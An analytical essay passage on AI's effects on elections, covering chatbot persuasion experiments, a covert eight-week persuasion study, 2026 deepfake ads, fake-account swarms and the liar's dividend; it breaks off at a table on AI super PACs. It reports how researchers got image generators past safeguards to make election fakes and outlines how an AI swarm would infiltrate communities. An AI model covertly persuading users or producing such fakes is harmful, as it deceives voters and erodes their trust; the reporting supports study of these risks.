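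This suggests that AI is most useful to governments that already control the press and the police. In Guriev and Treisman's theory, highly developed countries are hard to turn into informational autocracies because too many people are well informed and there are too many private media outlets to censor. AI could inform even more people by making expert knowledge easier to get, but it could also make censorship easier if people come to rely on a few assistants instead of many outlets.

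## How far chatbots change political views

A slanted chatbot threatens elections only if it changes what people believe or do. In most tests of this, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot that openly argued a case, and it usually persuaded some of them. In late 2026, one team reported that a chatbot hardly changed people's views when it quietly argued against them while people used it for their own purposes. How much influence owners and governments could gain depends largely on why these results differ.

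### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published the best-known test involving real candidates in *Nature* in December 2025. They asked more than 2,000 American adults to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, Scientific American reported. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

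A 3.9-point shift on this scale does not mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. If 100 stands for complete support for Harris, a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. One of the researchers told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect".

The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opinions moved by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had spent nine years making up their minds about Trump. The chatbots also strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them.

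According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. The warning may have made participants more resistant, but they also had a reason to stay and listen that most voters don't have.

### Why factual claims persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Science*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive commercial model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points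 compared with that group.

The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Some were to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and one was to provide facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction.

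Each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was also associated with about 0.3 points of extra movement in people's views. Most people arguing about rail fares can remember two or three statistics, but GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts.

Many of those claims were false. Across the study, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but for GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them wrong.

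When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive, so the false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce dozens of claims runs out of good ones. This is still bad for shared reality, because a voter could come away with half a dozen new false beliefs even if her opinion on the issue barely moved.

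These results partly undercut the idea that whoever owns the most computing power will be the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much compute adds only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A modest campaign group could do the same. A large lab might still have an edge if it kept better training methods secret, and it has far more conversations to learn from.

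### Does tailoring help?

A common fear is that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter's vulnerabilities. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues report testing a simple form of this in May 2024. They had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) and on whether teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom (1,819 people). Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that drew on their personal traits and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, which either argued directly or asked questions meant to help them find their own reasons to change. Control groups received no persuasion.

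Opinions generally moved 2.5 to 4 points. Tailored messages did no better than generic ones, though the experiments could have missed a difference smaller than about 1.5 points. With a much larger sample, Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information made messages more persuasive, but only by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point with any method they tried.

Argyle and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot was no more persuasive than a single message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41% to 52% more persuasive. Hackenburg's later study used newer models and longer conversations, which may explain the difference.

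Neither study gave the chatbot years of private conversations with the person it was trying to persuade. The results are therefore better evidence about a campaign that knows a voter's age and party than about an assistant with access to details of her debts, illnesses and family arguments.

### Comparisons with people and advertisements

If human persuaders did just as well, control of AI would give its owners less of an advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with increasingly skilled people, all trying to change British participants' views on political issues in written conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

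| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI, reviewing their conversations and seeing what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance.

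Speed explains much of AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage might be smaller in a televised debate or on a doorstep, where arguments have to be made at speaking speed.

Chatbots have also improved relative to advertisements. In the experiments Chen and colleagues published in 2025, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a 30- to 60-second video advertisement. Three of the same researchers later tested seven newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The models were considerably more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic position than for the Republican one.

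### Changing minds and changing behaviour

All the results so far come from survey answers, but an election depends on what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

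Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first, people also gave slightly more of their bonus to the organisation, about eight pence on average. In a separate test reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

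But the conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and found almost no correlation between the two effects (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot free to combine all the strategies.

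The lack of a correlation is only limited evidence against a link between opinion change and signing. A moderate correlation could go undetected with only fifteen combinations and eight strategies, especially since all eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts. The comparison is also between kinds of conversation rather than individual people, so it does not show whether people whose opinions changed were more likely to sign.

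Still, there is a plausible reason the effects would differ. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A woman who already wants electoral reform has little need for more facts about it, but she may sign if a chatbot asks her when and how she plans to do it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions, so they could miss this effect.

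But signing a petition during a paid survey is easy. The participants were already at a screen and gave the chatbot their attention for seven minutes. None of these experiments measured whether anyone voted.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, political scientists at Columbia and Yale, ran the most realistic test so far. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a daily news digest. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used the service for four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, the researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

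- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone
- 1,106 people got the same chatbot without the instruction
- 632 people also got the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end

Participants could talk about anything, and received $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. For example, if someone who opposed basic income asked about losing jobs to automation, the chatbot might say that regular payments could help.

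The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it relates to everyday questions about work and money. It is also a policy AI companies might actually want to promote.

After eight weeks, the hidden instruction had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions normally vary, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hidden instruction and by 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift can't be distinguished from zero, because the plausible range runs from a small loss to a gain of almost 4 points.

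The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. Five weeks in, it had raised the subject with only a third of them. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of everyone's news digest and added suggested questions about money to the home page, and by the end the figure had risen to 60%.

Low exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it because of the instruction, which is only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier use of the chatbot offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as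 those with the fewest openings, but their views did not change more.

An earlier test on the same service produced a stronger effect. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly told it to emphasise the mental health benefits to some of them. This group's views moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of people who got a balanced account. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and almost none after nine. A hidden slant can evidently change views when people are already discussing the subject.

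Comparing 0.034 with 0.36 probably exaggerates the advantage of an open conversation. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, while people in the stealth group might have last heard about basic income weeks before. In the *Science* study, only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14, which is four times the stealth effect rather than ten. Velez and his colleagues had planned another survey a month later, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

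The experiment has other limits:

- The participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general, and they knew they might encounter persuasive material.
- The chatbot received its instruction only through the system prompt. A company could also train a model to persuade or supply it with biased sources.
- Four weeks is a short time in which to come to trust an assistant.
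- Basic income is one obscure issue, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on a more polarised one.

### How many people have the conversation?

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The total effect is roughly the share of voters who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. If an open conversation raises support for a policy by 21 points and 5% of voters have one, total support rises by about 1 point (0.05 × 21). For this reason, Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the experiments above, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers should pay more attention to how many people see a message.

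The 5% is only an illustration. Velez and his colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who talks with Claude ten times a week would have an average of 0.4 conversations about elections in eight weeks. Politically engaged people, who are usually the hardest to persuade, probably have most of these conversations.

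A shift of one percentage point can still decide an election. In 2024 Trump won Wisconsin by 0.9 points, Michigan by 1.4 and Pennsylvania by 1.7. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so if 1% of voters in those three states had switched from Trump to Harris, she would have become president.

But the 21-point shift was on a policy that few people had thought about, and persuading voters to change candidates is harder. Voters have party loyalties and hear from both campaigns for months, while nobody in the experiment argued the other side. The researchers also counted neutral answers as opposition, which made a large shift easier because a person who moved from "neutral" to mild support counted as a new vote in favour.

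With the American result from *Nature* instead, a 3.9-point shift among 5% of Trump voters would move the average Trump voter by only 0.2 points on the preference scale. Few of the voters who shifted would have started close enough to the middle to change their vote. Much of the effect would also wear off within a month, so conversations in the summer would matter less than those in the last week of October.

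The larger figure may apply better to elections where voters know little about the choices. A ballot measure on water bonds has no party label, and neither do the candidates in many local races. A chatbot might be more useful to a company trying to defeat a local restriction on data centres than to one trying to decide a presidential election.

### Reasons to expect weak persuasion

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, expects AI to have little effect on election results in the near future. He cites the competition for people's attention and points out that people dismiss information from politicians and news outlets they distrust. He expects them to treat chatbots the same way.

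Some evidence supports that last prediction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. An owner who became known for slanting a chatbot could therefore lose influence over the people he most wanted to convert.

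People in the stealth group of the eight-week experiment were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, even though it was restrained. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But their trust in the service and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change. A company with few good competitors might accept these drawbacks.

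An owner who wants a larger effect has to make the chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder. Both make the slant easier to notice, as happened when Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. The ruler in Kunievsky's model, who can buy as much persuasion as she is willing to pay for, has the same problem.

### What owners could still do

The researchers nearly doubled exposure in three weeks with a news story and some suggested questions, without forcing anyone to talk about economics. This is a reason to be less reassured, because owners of popular chatbots control the same defaults. Some also own social media feeds, which can put a subject in front of people before they ask an assistant about it. More exposure did not visibly make the short asides more persuasive, but it could matter more if it led people to ask about the subject themselves.

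Nobody has tested how years of chatbot use affect political views. Weekly surveys during the eight-week experiment showed no sign that the effect was growing, but a person who has relied on an assistant for five years may check its answers less often. A company could also slant answers on many subjects slightly in the same direction instead of promoting one policy. That might have a larger effect, but outsiders would have more answers in which to spot the pattern.

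Getting supporters to vote may be easier than converting opponents. Suppose two candidates each have 500,000 supporters, and 60% of each group votes. A chatbot then talks with a tenth of one candidate's supporters and raises their turnout by 20 points, about as much as the conversations raised petition signing. That candidate would gain 10,000 votes and win by 1.6 points. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so 20 points is probably far too high. If turnout rose by only 2 points, the candidate would gain 1,000 votes and win by less than 0.2 points.

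A chatbot could help a candidate without saying anything false or arguing for her. It could remind her supporters about the election and help them find their polling place, but not do the same for her opponent's supporters. Someone checking its political answers for bias would find nothing wrong with them.

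## Faked evidence and doubt about real evidence

AI can also mislead voters without talking to them. It can be used to fake evidence, fake public support, or cast doubt on real evidence. A rival of the governor who gave a $40 million road contract to her brother's company could publish a fake video of her taking a bribe. The governor could pay for thousands of fake accounts that praise the new road, so that residents who dislike the deal think they are alone. If a reporter published the real contract, she could call it a forgery.

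A fake event has to look real and reach a lot of people. A false crowd has to look like many separate people who happen to agree. Casting doubt on real evidence is the easiest, because it only requires voters to know that convincing fakes exist.

### False events in the 2026 campaign

A faked event changes an election only if someone makes it, enough voters see it, they believe it or at least react to it, and the reaction lasts until they vote. AI has made fakes very cheap to produce, and in 2026 American campaigns paid to show them to voters.

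The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on advertisements made or enhanced with AI in the 2024 cycle. By May 2026 it had found 33 such advertisements, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October the count was 220 advertisements in 34 states and $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). After the election, Deck (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026) put the total at $187 million.

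The researchers identify AI advertisements by checking for disclaimers, following news reports, and having their staff watch for AI visuals. They consider their totals an undercount because many uses of AI leave no visible trace. But some of the growth could come from journalists and researchers looking harder. The totals also include advertisements that AI only enhanced, so $187 million is not the amount spent on deepfakes.

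AI advertisements are also a small part of campaign spending. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent about $463 million on US Senate races alone, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The AI advertisements found in the whole election cycle cost about two-fifths as much.

Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 advertisements in the October count, and Democrats paid for 12%. Only 27% of the advertisements carried a disclaimer. After the election, Deck put the Republican share at 90%. To raise the October share that far, campaigns would have had to release at least 200 more AI advertisements in the last few weeks, all of them Republican, so the two counts probably used different definitions.

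Many of the advertisements show scenes that never happened. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Another showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an online ad in which a fake Talarico speaks to the camera for more than a minute. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, told CNN's Dale that the face and voice were very good, with only a slight mismatch between sound and picture. PolitiFact reported that Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, posted six AI ads within several days that mocked Talarico. One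 showed him singing in a dress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

The advertisement from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, fabricated less. Walker (2026) explains in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that it combined real remarks by Talarico about religion and biological sex, changed some wording, removed some context, and had an AI copy of him deliver the result. This kind of fake is harder to rebut than a wholly invented scene because a voter who looks up the quotations will find that Talarico said something similar, and a campaign that complains about the differences has to repeat the remarks.

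Officials have also published altered images. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer arrested after a protest at a church in Minnesota. It had been altered to show her sobbing; her face was calm in the original, which the homeland security secretary had posted shortly before. A White House spokesman answered criticism by writing that "the memes will continue". In September 2025, Trump posted a fake video of two Democratic leaders in Congress, showing one in a cartoon sombrero and moustache. Hardly anyone could have mistaken the sombrero for reality, but the image of Levy Armstrong looked like a news photograph and came from an account that people expect to show what the government has done.

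People seem to find good fakes credible. In a Utah Valley University study, deepfakes scored at least as high as real videos for credibility and swayed opinion about as well, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This suggests that AI video is no more persuasive than real video. Its advantage is that a campaign can show an opponent doing something embarrassing that never happened.

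A fake may also influence people who know it is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings about that person even when they know the scene is synthetic. If she is right, a disclaimer would correct a voter's beliefs without fully removing those feelings.

### Can chatbots make fakes and spot them?

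Ordinary voters can produce false election evidence too. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

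The safeguards were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would only make a fake Homeland Security memo with a watermark labeling it as fictional, but a faster version removed the watermark when asked. Runway, an image and video generator, drew someone tampering with ordinary letters instead of ballots. The researchers gave that picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots.

When the researchers repeated their image requests in October, ChatGPT refused or made only cartoons. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

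The researchers also asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. They did much better with written claims. Six chatbots rejected every false statement they were given about rigged machines and illegal voters, even when the researchers pressed them, but they got some details wrong. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the claim that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

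So a chatbot will probably give a good answer to a voter who asks whether voting machines are rigged, but it may misidentify a fake photograph of ballot stuffing as real. Most voters' questions are probably simpler. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research on chatbot records which found that people with political questions mostly wanted simple facts, such as the date of an election.

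### False crowds

A false crowd exploits people's habit of treating agreement among others as evidence. This habit is sensible when the others have made up their minds separately.

Suppose a resident has no idea whether the road contract was corrupt, and thinks each of her neighbours is 60% likely to judge it correctly. If ten neighbours independently tell her it was honest, the odds that it was are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so she should be 98% sure. If the neighbours are really ten accounts run by one person, their agreement should count as one opinion at most, and as no evidence at all if that person works for the governor.

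Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI to remove this weakness. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

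An operation would run roughly as follows:

1. The agents map a social network and find communities worth entering.
2. Each agent joins one as an ordinary member, with its own face, slang and posting hours.
3. The agents introduce the same claim in many communities, worded differently for each, and like one another's posts.
4. They measure which versions get a response and spread the successful ones.
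5. Real members conclude that people like them hold this view, and some adopt or repeat it.

Schroeder and colleagues think such a swarm could not only promote a policy but also drive a journalist or an official out of public life with abuse that looked like spontaneous public anger. It could also spread doubts about election commissions and courts until voters would accept a postponed election. Its posts could end up in the training data of future chatbots, as the Pravda network's articles may have done.

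Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts and whether people move to smaller groups or return to professional news outlets. A platform might also tolerate the fake accounts because they increase the activity figures that bring in advertising. Politicians would have to pass any rules, but they are often among the main sources of misleading material.

The operations exposed so far have mostly had little reach. The best-measured one, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 election, predates generative AI. It used fake American accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust and that its human staff limited its speed and scale.

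In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a 1-to-6 scale of reach, where 6 means an operation has provoked a policy response or a call for violence. In 2025 Anthropic described an operation that was closer to a swarm, in which a commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

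An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used existing news outlets to find an audience. According to Ahmed, its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing was convincing enough that legitimate outlets published it. Readers who would have ignored an unknown account had a reason to trust a story in a newspaper they knew. However, the number of published stories doesn't show how many people read them or changed their minds because of them.

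These cases may also be too reassuring, because they include only the operations that somebody caught. An AI company can see what people do with its own models but not what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers. A really successful swarm would look like a popular movement, so investigators might never think to examine it.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about real evidence can spread even if no fake deceives anyone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why.

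Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a politician took a bribe. A damning video then appears. She believes that such a video would surface in 80% of cases where the politician was guilty. What she should conclude depends on how often she thinks one would surface if he were innocent, which would require a fake. Her new belief in his guilt is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *f*)

where *f* is the chance of a damning video of an innocent politician. If *f* is 1%, her belief rises from 30% to 97%. If *f* is 40%, it rises only to 46%. The video is the same in both cases, and so is the politician.

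A guilty politician can therefore benefit from the liar's dividend by raising the voter's estimate of *f*, without having to prove that the video is fake. Every well-publicised deepfake also raises that estimate.

The rule also shows what happens to voters who start out disagreeing. The table adds a supporter, who at first thinks there is a 10% chance the politician is guilty, and an opponent, who starts at 70%.

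| | Before the video | After it, if *f* is 1% | After it, if *f* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Undecided voter | 30% | 97% | 46% |
| Opponent | 70% | 99% | 82% |

When fakes are rare, the video narrows the gap between the supporter and the opponent from 60 points to about 10. When fakes are common, the gap widens slightly to 64. Both have reasoned correctly, but the video no longer helps them agree. This is probably the most direct way fakery could damage shared reality, because each side keeps the beliefs it already had.

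Independent evidence, such as bank records, a witness or a second camera, can repair some of the damage. At an *f* of 40%, the video doubles the odds of guilt. Seven independent pieces of evidence of that quality would take the undecided voter past a 97% probability of guilt. Seven clips from one anonymous account would not be independent, since one person could have faked them all.

Doubt is sometimes justified. If 40% of innocent politicians really faced fake videos, 46% would be the right conclusion, and a voter who assumed that fakes were rare would wrongly condemn many innocent politicians. Voters discount real evidence too much when they think fakes are more common than they are. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring, so people come to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

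Politicians can dismiss real evidence by claiming that AI generated it. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. After his press office had treated the video as genuine, Trump told reporters it was probably AI, and added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Walker that such dismissals worry him more than voters being fooled by fakes.

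### Does crying "fake" work?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the main experimental test in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as false. The politician either stressed that people can't know what is true these days or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally.

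Both kinds raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. They did not lower people's general trust in the media.

The difference between text and video fits the Bayes example. Anyone can make up a written story, so readers already think false ones are fairly common, and a denial is easy to believe. Most participants presumably still thought fake videos were rare, which would make a denial harder to believe. These experiments predate cheap, realistic AI video, so video may now offer less protection against false denials. Repeating the video experiments with people who had just lived through the 2026 campaign would help show whether it does.

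Bayes' rule explains only some of the findings. A politician who rallies supporters against his enemies can gain support without changing anyone's mind about the facts, because some voters will forgive a bribe if they think the other side is worse. Better evidence would do little to change those voters' support.

Warnings about deepfakes, like a politician's denial, can make people doubt real evidence. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings did not help people identify manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think any video was fake, including real ones. News coverage of the danger could therefore contribute to the liar's dividend, although ending that coverage would hardly be a solution.

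### The case that the danger is overstated

The year 2024 mostly wasn't the "first AI election" that The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls many people expecting. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections, according to VICE.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Some campaigns used AI to translate speeches, for instance, and journalists in Venezuela used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Similarly, Indonesia's Golkar party released a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024), and viewers knew that he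 was dead.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. It was usually a few hundred dollars at most. They conclude that AI was seldom necessary. Misleadingly edited clips and old photographs with false captions served the same purpose and were far more common.

They argue more broadly that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already had far more false stories than anyone could read, so new ones mainly take readers from the others. People who look for such stories tend to hold the views the stories support already. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that voters' choices depend much more on their circumstances, their party loyalties and what leading politicians tell them than on misinformation.

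Prominent people can spread a falsehood without any technology. PolitiFact points to Trump's repeated false claim in 2024 that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote. By that October, more than half of Americans were worried about noncitizens voting. A deepfake could have added little to speeches that news channels were already covering widely.

The sceptics' reasoning also implies that excessive doubt could do more harm than belief in fakes, as Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argued in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman sees 100 news reports in a month, 95 true and 5 false, and believes 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If AI doubled the number of false reports, she would believe 1.5 more false reports. If worry about fakes cut her trust in true reports from 60% to 55%, she would believe almost five fewer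 true ones.

The sceptics are convincing about 2024, and the results for the 2016 Russian campaign support them, but their arguments apply less well to some newer uses of AI. A few hundred dollars is a small price for one fake photograph but a large one for each of 100,000 different messages, so we can learn little about swarms from the cost comparison. A voice actor can imitate a candidate's voice, but until recently nobody could cheaply produce a convincing one-minute video of the candidate speaking. The demand argument is about whether people seek out false stories, but people who have never seen a deepfake can come to doubt real evidence because they have heard that deepfakes exist.

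### What the 2026 elections add

Paid advertising in 2026 weakened the sceptics' argument that most false stories reach few people. People have to find a false story on an obscure website, but a television advertisement reaches them during a football game whether they want it or not. With $187 million, campaigns could buy a larger audience than most false stories get.

At the $100 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for ordinary video advertisements, $187 million would win over about 1.9 million people, whether a camera or a computer produced the pictures. AI adds something only if the same money persuades more people than before, or persuades them of things that never happened. Consumers tend to prefer advertisements made by people, according to a study described in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026).

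In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said. Kreps told Walker that Paxton took a needless risk, because the public's distrust of AI could extend to him, and using Talarico's real words might have served him better. But a campaign can still run such an ad if it thinks the ad will gain more votes than it loses, and an outside group with a forgettable name has even less reason to fear voters' disapproval.

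Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. He might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory doesn't show that they had no effect. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The fears of unrest did not come true. Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, found in *After the Vote* that the results increased tension in online political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity.

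No study seems to have measured how AI advertisements, false crowds or claims of fakery changed votes in 2026. The experiments above measured credibility, opinions and stated support. To measure the effect on votes, a campaign or platform would have to show an AI advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional version of the same message in others, then compare the election results. Campaigns have little reason to publish such a test, and platforms that ran one would have to admit to experimenting on an election.

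Even that test would miss people who stop trying to work out what is true. One person interviewed by NPR after the 2024 elections described a general pollution of the information environment in which people "just started to give up". Someone who gives up may keep voting for the same party, so the election results would look normal even though her vote no longer depended on what the politician had done.

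## AI industry money in the 2026 US elections

AI owners can also try to influence elections the traditional way, by funding campaigns. In 2026, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The results offer some evidence on whether AI owners can use their money to get around voters, although the donors disagreed about what they wanted from their spending.

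### Who paid, and what they wanted

| Network | Main known donors | Aim | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
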